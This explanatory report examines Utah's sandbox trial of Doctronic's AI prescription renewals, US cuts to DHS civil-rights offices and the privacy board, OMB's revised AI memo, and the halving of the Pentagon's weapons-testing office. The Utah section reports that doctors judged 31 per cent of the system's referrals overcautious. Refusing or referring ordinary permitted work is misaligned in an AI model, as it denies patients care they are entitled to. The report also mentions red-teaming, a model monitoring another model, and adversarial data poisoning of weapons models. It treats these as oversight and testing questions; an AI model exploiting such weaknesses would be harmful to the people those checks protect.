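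Doctronic's system uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Outsiders can't find its faults by reading its rules, as they could have with Robodebt, so the trial's safety depends much more on testing.

### How Utah relaxes its own rules

Utah's legislature created a regulatory sandbox for AI in 2024. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a new product on real customers for a limited time, with some rules relaxed and closer supervision. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

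All parties signed the contract in October 2025, although the state published it in 2026 under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It lets Doctronic's system authorise prescription renewals, and the Division promises not to pursue the company for practising without a licence. The agreement also relaxes parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

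The Division's promise covers any clinician who serves only as "the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. As under an Australian deeming provision, a computer's decision is attributed to a person, but Utah exempts the doctor from the professional discipline a prescriber would normally be subject to.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The trial therefore also depends on the FDA, which could change its mind.

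### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and his prescription has run out.

1. **Identity.** Doctronic tells him that he is dealing with generative AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the state. He opens a free account and proves who he is through an outside verification service.
2. **Prescription history.** He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name to his identity and checks the drug and dose against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.
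3. **Questions.** The system asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. **Decision.** It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers him to a doctor, for example because his answers conflict. He can also ask for a doctor at any point, whereas Colorado's new law offers human review only after an adverse decision.
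5. **Pharmacy.** An approved renewal, for 30, 60 or 90 days, goes to his pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The system may not start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

Most of the clinical information comes from the patient, who may not know that anything is wrong. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril and the system can't. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office concedes that a full health record would show laboratory results, blood pressure trends and new diagnoses that Surescripts does not reliably hold.

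The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note their reasons if they decline. It cited an estimate by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them would lose access if the state made records compulsory. It pointed out that doctors often approve renewals with little review, and that pharmacists may issue emergency refills without a full record. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the system with an ideal doctor. But the office accepts in the same memorandum that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

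### The 192 drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers, statins and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the memorandum also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests to statins, yet both are on the list. It proposes requiring patients to have current laboratory results on file before the system renews three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), and removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Slides from the State of Utah later reported that one drug had been removed from the list, presumably flecainide.

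Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs, so outside criticism improved the trial, but only months after launch. The office had consulted clinicians earlier and still left flecainide on the list.

### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
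| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

In phase 1 the doctor is what Baum and Laux call a gate, but in phase 2 a doctor may find a mistake after the patient has started taking the tablets.

The agreement requires checks for the first 250 patients in total, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same number. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) both report that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, a rule the agreement does not contain. Because the list has nine classes, that rule would require 2,250 checks.

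Phase 1 covers 250 patients and 192 drugs, or about 1.3 patients per drug, so doctors could finish it without seeing any renewals of some drugs. Even if they found no dangerous mistakes in the 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The 1,000 patients in phase 2 would narrow that range considerably, but they would take the drugs before anyone checked the renewals.

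Phase 3 would measure common faults well but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose the system handles 2,000 renewals in a month and two of them are dangerous. A random 5 per cent sample has about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them. Doctronic also plans to have another language model review every conversation, though it might miss the same faults as the first.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no minimum results. Utah's later agreement with Nolla Health, an acne service, does set minimums. Two doctors must check each prescription in the first phase, and Nolla can move to the next phase only if its system agrees with them at least 95 per cent of the time and refers every case it is required to refer, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare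 Pilots* (2026).

### What the company and the state have measured

Doctronic's proposal cites a 99.2 per cent match between its system's treatment plans and those of doctors. The figure comes from a company study, co-written by both founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 per cent of cases, but different diagnoses can call for the same treatment. Urgent care is a poor test for renewals because the doctor starts with a new complaint, whereas the main question in a renewal is whether anything has changed since the last visit.

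TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious.

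So in every 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven that a doctor wanted to look into further, and sent about nine to a doctor unnecessarily. An agreement rate of 91 per cent would also fall short of the 95 per cent that Nolla Health must reach, though the two trials may measure agreement slightly differently.

The state replies that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risks. That is reassuring, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each case on information the system had gathered, so if the system failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might see a file that looked complete and agree. The AI office has started an independent review, which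 could test for this by having a doctor interview some patients again.

### Access and cost

The argument for the trial is mainly about access. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The AI office cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a hospital group, expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035.

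A renewal costs the patient US$4, compared with US$39 for a Doctronic video visit. The company told Medical Economics that the fee covers checking identity and retrieving records. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which requires Doctronic to pay for the identity checks itself.

About three months after launch, Utah's AI office wrote on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it lacked robust evidence of benefits and would measure most of them in later phases. Establishing safety first is reasonable, but the state could then reduce the doctors' checks before it knows whether patients benefit.

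### The medical board and the security test

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for each refill, and that patients who keep renewing without this may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, had also warned of "serious risks" if doctors were not involved.

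The state refused the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the trial if the system missed its safety benchmarks. It also reminded the board of its advisory role and offered to involve it more in future.

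The state was right that phase 1 is close to ordinary practice, so an immediate suspension would have prevented little harm. But the medical board was also objecting to what comes after phase 1. Utah left the board out of the decision, even though the agreement promises to share the trial's results with it. The state did not close or defund the board.

The AI office acknowledges that an outside "red-teaming" report, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, identified potential vulnerabilities. It says that safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. Those stops remove the most obvious reason to attack the system, but the office doesn't address patients who give false answers because they badly want a drug on the list.

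### Who is liable, and how the trial ends

The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover claims against the AI office and the Division. But in its own terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to US$200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed two drugs every month would pay US$48 in fees over six months, so the limit would have been US$200, however serious the injury.

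In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the trial. The state's slides list updated terms on liability among the changes. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the system, but the agreement does not require it. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, who considered the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

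Either the AI office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If the company breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the Division can enforce the law as usual.

The original term expired around 24 October 2026. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 months, and it is unclear whether the state granted one. Without an extension, the company has no more legal protection than any other unlicensed prescriber. The trial was still in phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare described the five-month results, and KPCW still listed it among the office's projects in early October.

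### A temporary permission or a permanent one

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would permanently change federal drug law so that an AI system could qualify as a practitioner who may prescribe, provided that the state concerned authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House of Representatives sent it to its Energy and Commerce Committee. It had evidently not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press described federal law as still ruling out AI prescribing. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

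The bill is stricter than Utah in one respect, since Utah let patients use Doctronic's system without waiting for the FDA to examine it. But the bill has no trial period, no set number of cases for doctors to check and no expiry date. If a system later proved unsafe, it would stay authorised until the FDA or the state withdrew its authorisation. Utah's permission ends unless somebody renews it, so the company has to show that the trial should continue. Australia's disability law and New Zealand's welfare law set no such deadline for their agencies.

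Utah's method weakens democratic control, however. Officials negotiated the agreement with the company, and the AI office's director can amend the safety plan in writing after consulting the Division. This makes it as easy to add a dangerous drug to the list as to remove one. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Utah's sandbox has widened. In October 2026, nine months after announcing a trial limited to existing prescriptions, the state announced that Nolla Health's software could issue new ones for acne, though under a separate agreement with its own checks.

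The state can also stop the trial most easily in phase 1, when few patients depend on the system and doctors compare every recommendation with their own judgement. By phase 3, some patients may have no other regular source of prescriptions, and the state would have to decide whether to cut them off when doctors are checking at most one renewal in ten.

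## Cuts to United States civil rights and privacy watchdogs

In January 2025 the US federal government removed two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving the board unable to open new projects. In March the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) moved to close its civil rights office and two ombudsman offices.

Both bodies could examine machine-learning systems such as facial recognition, though neither dealt mainly with AI. In April the White House also replaced the safeguards that federal agencies must apply when they use AI. There is good evidence of the cuts, the new rules and a sharp rise in the number of AI systems, but the claim that the cuts led to more harm is an inference with only weak support so far.

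### Three offices at Homeland Security

Congress created the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL) when it created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002. The office advises the department on rights and investigates complaints, according to CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services*. Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security's Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*, a page by lawyers who sued over the closures, lists facial recognition at airports and excessive force by Border Patrol agents among the subjects of those complaints. DHS also had two ombudsmen, one who helped immigrants who had trouble getting work permits or green cards and one who monitored detention centres.

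CRCL belonged to the department it checked, so it was less independent than a court or an outside tribunal, but it could look for patterns across many small complaints. If an airport camera wrongly matches a woman to someone on a watch list and officers hold her for 20 minutes, she has little reason to hire a lawyer. But if 40 travellers complain to the same office, its staff may notice that the camera keeps making the same mistake.

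On 21 March 2025 DHS announced that it would close all three offices and dismiss nearly all their employees, according to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*. More than 300 employees faced dismissal. More than 100 of them worked at CRCL, where managers gave staff 60 days' leave to find another government job before losing their own, according to press reports cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman* (2025).

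The department's spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said that the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Aides Shutter Homeland Security Civil Rights Office*, she also accused the detention ombudsman of misusing public money by facilitating complaints "that encourage illegal immigration". The cuts fitted a wider policy under which every federal agency had to submit plans by 13 March to eliminate positions and consolidate programmes, according to ABC News' *Homeland Security makes cuts to offices overseeing civil rights*.

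The complaint about speed is probably partly true, since officers can't do other work while they answer an investigator's questions. But any working check takes some time. To establish that CRCL took too much, DHS would need to show how many operations the office delayed, for how long, and how often the complaints behind the delays proved groundless.

CRCL's work also went beyond immigration. Former staff told ProPublica that the office had been investigating whether federal disaster workers skipped houses with signs supporting Donald Trump. They also said that dozens of investigative memos, which CRCL had published to be more transparent, disappeared from its website before the closure. The effect is much the same as when the Robodebt rulings were kept private, because people with new complaints can no longer easily learn that the office upheld an old one.

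### A lawsuit and a notice on a website

Before the cuts, Senators Gary Peters and Dick Durbin warned the department that a statute required CRCL's role, according to NPR's *Homeland Security makes cuts to civil rights and immigration oversight offices* (2025). Three non-profit organisations sued on 24 April 2025, arguing that a department can't abolish offices that Congress created and funded.

On 23 May, the judge refused to stop the dismissals, which were due to take effect that day, but ordered DHS to post notices that the offices remained open. DHS also announced that it would not abolish the offices after all. According to the notices, quoted in Tahirih Justice Center's *Shuttering of the DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, each office "continues to exist and will perform its statutorily required functions".

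That concession weakened the lawsuit. In July the court denied an injunction as moot, meaning it saw no remaining dispute for an injunction to settle, and in March 2026 it refused to reconsider. The plaintiffs had meanwhile asked for a final ruling that the closures violated administrative law and the separation of powers. Public Citizen reports no decision on that request.

The three offices exist in law. Neither Public Citizen nor Democracy Forward says how many people work there now, and the notices promise that the offices' functions will be performed but don't commit to a staffing level. An office with a handful of employees could formally keep that promise by registering complaints it has no time to investigate. For comparison, Australia's Administrative Review Council existed only in law for years.

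### A privacy board with one member

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) on the advice of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The board's job is to balance counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties. It should have five members from both parties. The president nominates them, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms.

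On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, the White House personnel office asked two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. They did not resign, and the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already leaving, so Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left.

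Without a quorum the board can't open or close a project, though its staff can continue work it has already approved, according to the news site The Record. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* reports that Williams told a conference PCLOB was still "open for business" and had lacked a quorum several times before. She was right about the precedents, but this time a president caused the gap by removing members, one of whom expected to serve for several more years.

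Under this rule, PCLOB could not begin a review if an intelligence agency started using a language model to choose which intercepted messages its analysts read. But not all of the board's AI work stopped. Staff could continue a facial recognition project that the board had approved before January 2025, although the board could not formally finish it.

LeBlanc, who was fighting for his own job at the time, told Just Security that weak oversight could expose Americans to excessive surveillance. He also raised two problems that don't depend on who holds that job. Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, was due for renewal in 2026, and Congress would have to debate the renewal without a working board. The agreement that allows companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on PCLOB's independent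 reports.

### The removal case after Trump v. Slaughter

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals of LeBlanc and Felten were unlawful and ordered their reinstatement. The government appealed, and in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether to suspend his order. It saw no reason to treat PCLOB differently from two employment boards whose dismissed members the Supreme Court had kept out of office while their cases continued. LeBlanc and Felten argued that their removal left the board unable to do its legal duties. The court answered that the Supreme Court had sided with the president despite hearing a similar argument.

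In October the appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that condemned the ruling, says the Court held that Congress can't protect the heads of most independent agencies from dismissal without cause. If that summary is accurate, LeBlanc and Felten now have to show that PCLOB is an exception, which looks difficult.

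The ruling also reduces what a new quorum would achieve. Trump or a later president could fill the empty seats at any time, but a member who signed an unwelcome report could lose the job soon afterward.

There is a democratic argument for letting the president remove his appointees. They use public power, but voters can remove only the president, so an injunction that shields them from him would "sever a key constitutional link", in the D.C. Circuit's words. That is a good reason for a president to control officials who carry out policy. It is a weaker reason for him to control a board that mainly examines what those officials do, because he may have ordered the programme the board is examining.

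### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies how they may use AI. In 2024, under President Biden, it issued its first full set of safeguards in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 April 2025, 13 days after the DHS announcement, it replaced them with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

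Both memoranda cover machine learning and leave out systems that only follow rules written by people, so neither would have applied to Robodebt's division by 26. Their main duties apply only to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. M-25-21 calls such uses "high-impact".

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
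|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | In conditions as close as possible to real ones; no use if the results don't show benefits and lower risks | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes; small, short pilots exempt |
| Independent review | By someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | The same |
| Checks during use | Human review at least yearly, with new real-world tests | Periodic tests and human review, "where feasible" |
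| Discrimination | Comparison of results between demographic groups; an end to use if the agency can't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | A description of data on protected groups and of planned measures against harm; no compulsory comparison |
| Human oversight | A list of decisions that the AI may not take without extra human oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
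| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for AI that affects rights | None |
| Appeal to a human | Where practicable | "When appropriate" |
| Choice of a human instead | Where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Waivers | If a duty would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same grounds |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much OMB kept, and it has a good case on testing, impact assessments and human intervention. It also describes M-25-21's duty to disclose waivers as new, but M-24-10 already referred to publication requirements for them. The White House, by contrast, claimed in a fact sheet that the memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" (quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*). The Federation of American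 Scientists' description is closest to the text. It finds similar elements in a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency.

The loss of notice matters most to the person affected. Suppose a model at the Department of Veterans Affairs flags a veteran's benefit claim as probable fraud, and her payments stop. Under M-24-10, the department would normally have had to tell her that AI had led to the decision, whom to contact and how to appeal. Under M-25-21, she should still get a human review when appropriate, but OMB no longer requires the department to mention the model. Without that notice, she might send more medical evidence when the model had actually misclassified two separate payments as duplicates. Other laws may still entitle her to reasons. The earlier right to choose a human instead of AI would not have helped her, because it did not cover fraud detection.

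A month earlier, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union had sent OMB a letter asking it to keep both the notices and the public lists of AI systems (ACLU, 2025). OMB kept only the lists. Some scholars have missed the change. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes that M-24-10 "now requires" safeguards including notice, although OMB rescinded that memo in April 2025.

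A less visible change is in how agencies train the people who supervise AI. M-24-10 explicitly told agencies to combat automation bias, whereas M-25-21 asks only that operators learn to "manage associated risks". In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on a system when it gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. Naming the bias in a memorandum would not remove it, but an agency that trains staff only to operate a tool may never test whether they can still catch its mistakes.

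M-25-21 also moves the decision to accept a risk closer to the people who want the system. Agencies must let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risks, and OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are responsible for the programme's results. These officials know the work well but also have a reason to launch on time. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards and is also meant to promote AI. MeriTalk reports that the White House wanted these officers to be "change agents and AI advocates".

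Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, defended the new policy by blaming slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House (2025)). Some of the old duties did take time, and a faster system might help a veteran who has waited months for a decision. But the memorandum sets no target for how much time to save. It also states that it creates no rights for the public, so the veteran could not sue the department for ignoring the memorandum.

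### More AI, counted by its users

Agencies must list their AI uses every year. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 uses at 41 agencies for 2024, and ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 3,611 at 56 agencies for 2025. That is a rise of 69 per cent, although ExecutiveGov writes that the total more than doubled, perhaps because it started from an earlier count. Part of the rise comes from the 15 additional agencies, but the average per agency also rose by roughly a quarter, from 52 to about 64.

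Most of these uses, such as summarising documents, are harmless or nearly so. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). The 445 make up about 12 per cent of the total. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* had earlier put the share at about 13 per cent under M-24-10's definitions, so risky uses seem to have grown roughly in line with the rest.

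The use of AI in law enforcement also grew. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the Justice Department listed 315 uses in 2025, nearly 31 per cent more than the year before, and that the FBI went from 19 to 50. Nine of the FBI's uses are high-impact, including facial recognition. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* notes that the department withheld some entries because of restrictions on sharing information, so the true number is higher.

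Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the new safeguards to high-impact systems or switch the systems off. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Veterans Affairs, the State Department, NASA and several others reported that they had complied. Some were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Several other agencies edited their inventories around the deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from particular systems instead.

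When an agency removes the high-impact label from a use, it also removes the duty to test the system, and the agency itself judges whether the label fits. It may have good grounds for removing the label. For example, a tool that drafts a summary for a doctor might not be the principal basis of any decision. M-25-21 requires a public explanation when an agency decides that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes is not high-impact. An outside auditor could start with those explanations.

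Federal AI use grew while DHS and PCLOB lost most of their capacity to check it. The cuts probably did not cause the growth. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes how presidents of both parties had been encouraging agencies to adopt AI since at least 2020. The inventories do not record how many people an AI system wrongly refused, stopped or accused. Complaint numbers will also be hard to interpret. If CRCL receives fewer complaints about facial recognition next year, the cameras may have improved, or travellers may have stopped complaining because they think nobody will read their complaints.

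### Inspectors general, courts and Congress

Defenders of the cuts can argue that these bodies duplicated the work of others. Every large department has an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct and reports to both the department and Congress. Courts can stop unlawful conduct, and congressional committees can question officials and withhold money.

The offices' work did overlap. Democracy Forward describes both CRCL and the detention ombudsman as handling complaints of excessive force, and a merger might have saved money without leaving detainees worse off. But DHS moved against all three offices on the same day. Democracy Forward reports that DHS also told staff to stop work immediately and not to transfer complaints or ongoing investigations to other departments, which suggests it did not expect anyone else to take over the work.

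On 24 January 2025, three days after the White House wrote to the PCLOB members, Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

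After a president dismisses an inspector general, the office's investigators stay, and an acting head can continue their work. Trump kept the inspector general at DHS, so people could still take complaints about the department there. But he dismissed the one at Veterans Affairs, which runs nearly half of all high-impact federal AI. A successor who knows why the previous inspector general left may hesitate to publish a damaging report, though it is hard to prove that a report would otherwise have been tougher.

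Courts have been slow. Nine months after filing the DHS lawsuit, the plaintiffs still had no ruling on their main claim and asked the court for one. By then, the staff had lost their jobs. Lawsuits also depend on plaintiffs knowing what happened to them, which M-25-21 has made less likely by dropping the notice. In Congress, two senators told DHS before the cuts that the law required CRCL, but the department went ahead.

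Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which the president's departments don't control. GAO selected 12 agencies for an audit of generative AI and checked the inventories of 11 of them. It left the Defense Department out of the inventory check because the department is exempt from some of the reporting rules. The department also halved its weapons-testing office in 2025. GAO can carry out systemic audits, which single complaints never produce, but it is a poor substitute for an office that responds to individuals, such as the woman whom officers held at the airport.

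Intelligence agencies have the weakest checks. M-25-21 exempts them from the safeguards for high-impact AI and from the public inventory, and it does not apply to national security systems. People under surveillance rarely know enough to sue. The agencies' inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can still investigate. Congress created PCLOB to review counterterrorism programmes from outside the agencies, but it can't open a new project until it has a quorum again.

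## The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, cut by half in 2025

The US Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons of every kind, with or without AI, work in combat-like conditions. It also wrote the department's rules for testing AI-enabled weapons in those conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilian posts. The office lost most of its staff while the department was pressing to adopt more AI-enabled weapons.

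### A tester that doesn't answer to the buyer

The army, navy and air force buy most American weapons and also run most of the tests. Their programme managers want to deliver on time, and a bad test result can delay or end a programme. In 1983 Congress created an office to provide an outside check, which the Senate approved by 91 votes to 5. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the scandals that led to this decision included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed its tests.

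DOT&E oversees tests that the military services run themselves. If the navy wants a robotic patrol boat, for example, its own test command tries the boat at sea with ordinary sailors. DOT&E approves the test plan beforehand, examines the results and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. If the boat loses its way in heavy rain, an admiral who still wants it can't hide that from Congress.

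The office advises but does not decide what to buy, so its influence depends on its staff's expertise and standing. Its deputy directors used to rank roughly with a two-star general in dealings with the military services, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### Why an AI system is harder to test

A machine-learning model has no hand-written logic for testers to check, and training it twice on the same data can produce two different models. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, therefore requires testers to keep an independent set of examples that the developers never see. Some of the examples resemble the training data and some don't. A developer who knew them could tune the model to pass, and the result would be a poor measure of its performance in battle.

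Suppose a drone uses a model to tell tanks from other vehicles, and the model correctly identifies 95 per cent of each. If testers show it equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, 95 per cent of its tank alerts will be correct. But on a real road, perhaps one vehicle in 100 is a tank. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the model would flag 95 of the 100 tanks and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16 per cent of its alerts would be correct, even though the model is as accurate as before.

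Snow, smoke or an unfamiliar type of truck could then reduce the accuracy itself. An enemy may disguise vehicles to fool the model or corrupt the data it learns from, and the manual requires testers to consider such attacks. The model may also perform differently once engineers compress it to fit the drone's computer. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a system "may not correlate directly to operational performance".

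Testers also have to find out whether the operator can predict what the system will do and whether she notices when it goes wrong. They have to test again after delivery, because performance can drift as the battlefield changes or as engineers update the model. A conventional weapon changes much less after it passes its tests, so losing testers probably weakens the testing of AI systems more than that of most other weapons.

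The manual's one large gap is that it leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature.

### Thirty posts and seven days

Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He gave the department seven days to end contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than US$300 million a year, but he didn't list the functions or explain the saving. MeriTalk reported that the department's stated aim was to remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system".

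The size of the cut depends on whether one counts people or authorised posts. A defence official said the office was cut by more than half from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times (2025). GAO, Congress's auditor, counts authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, or by 76 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of the 126 posts were filled.

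The office had regained some posts by January 2026, bringing its total to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber programme had nine of its original ten posts, but land warfare had only five of its 19.

The contractors included analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the department's raw test data. When their work stopped, DOT&E's remaining staff had trouble getting that data for about two months. Meanwhile, the remaining staff were taking over dismissed colleagues' programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, such as electronic warfare. GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

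The AI test manual apparently survived the cuts, since mid-2025 slides by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, still list it among the department's policies. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) also issued a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, which comes before operational testing. But DOT&E closed the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, which was the obvious office to write the missing rules on generative AI.

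### Fewer programmes, fewer public reports

DOT&E's list of the programmes it oversees held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain all of that drop, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. DOT&E removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and those are the removals that deserve an explanation.

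Each employee had more to do even after the list was shortened. The office had about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the order and 3.8 afterwards, with 173 programmes and 45 posts.

Many new weapons also never reach the list. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track that lets the services skip some of the usual steps. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on it, although Congress had given the office US$10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. DOT&E's staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A robotic boat developed this way might therefore get no outside check.

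By the end of July 2026 the department had also removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a department identity card to see them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the official reason is that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

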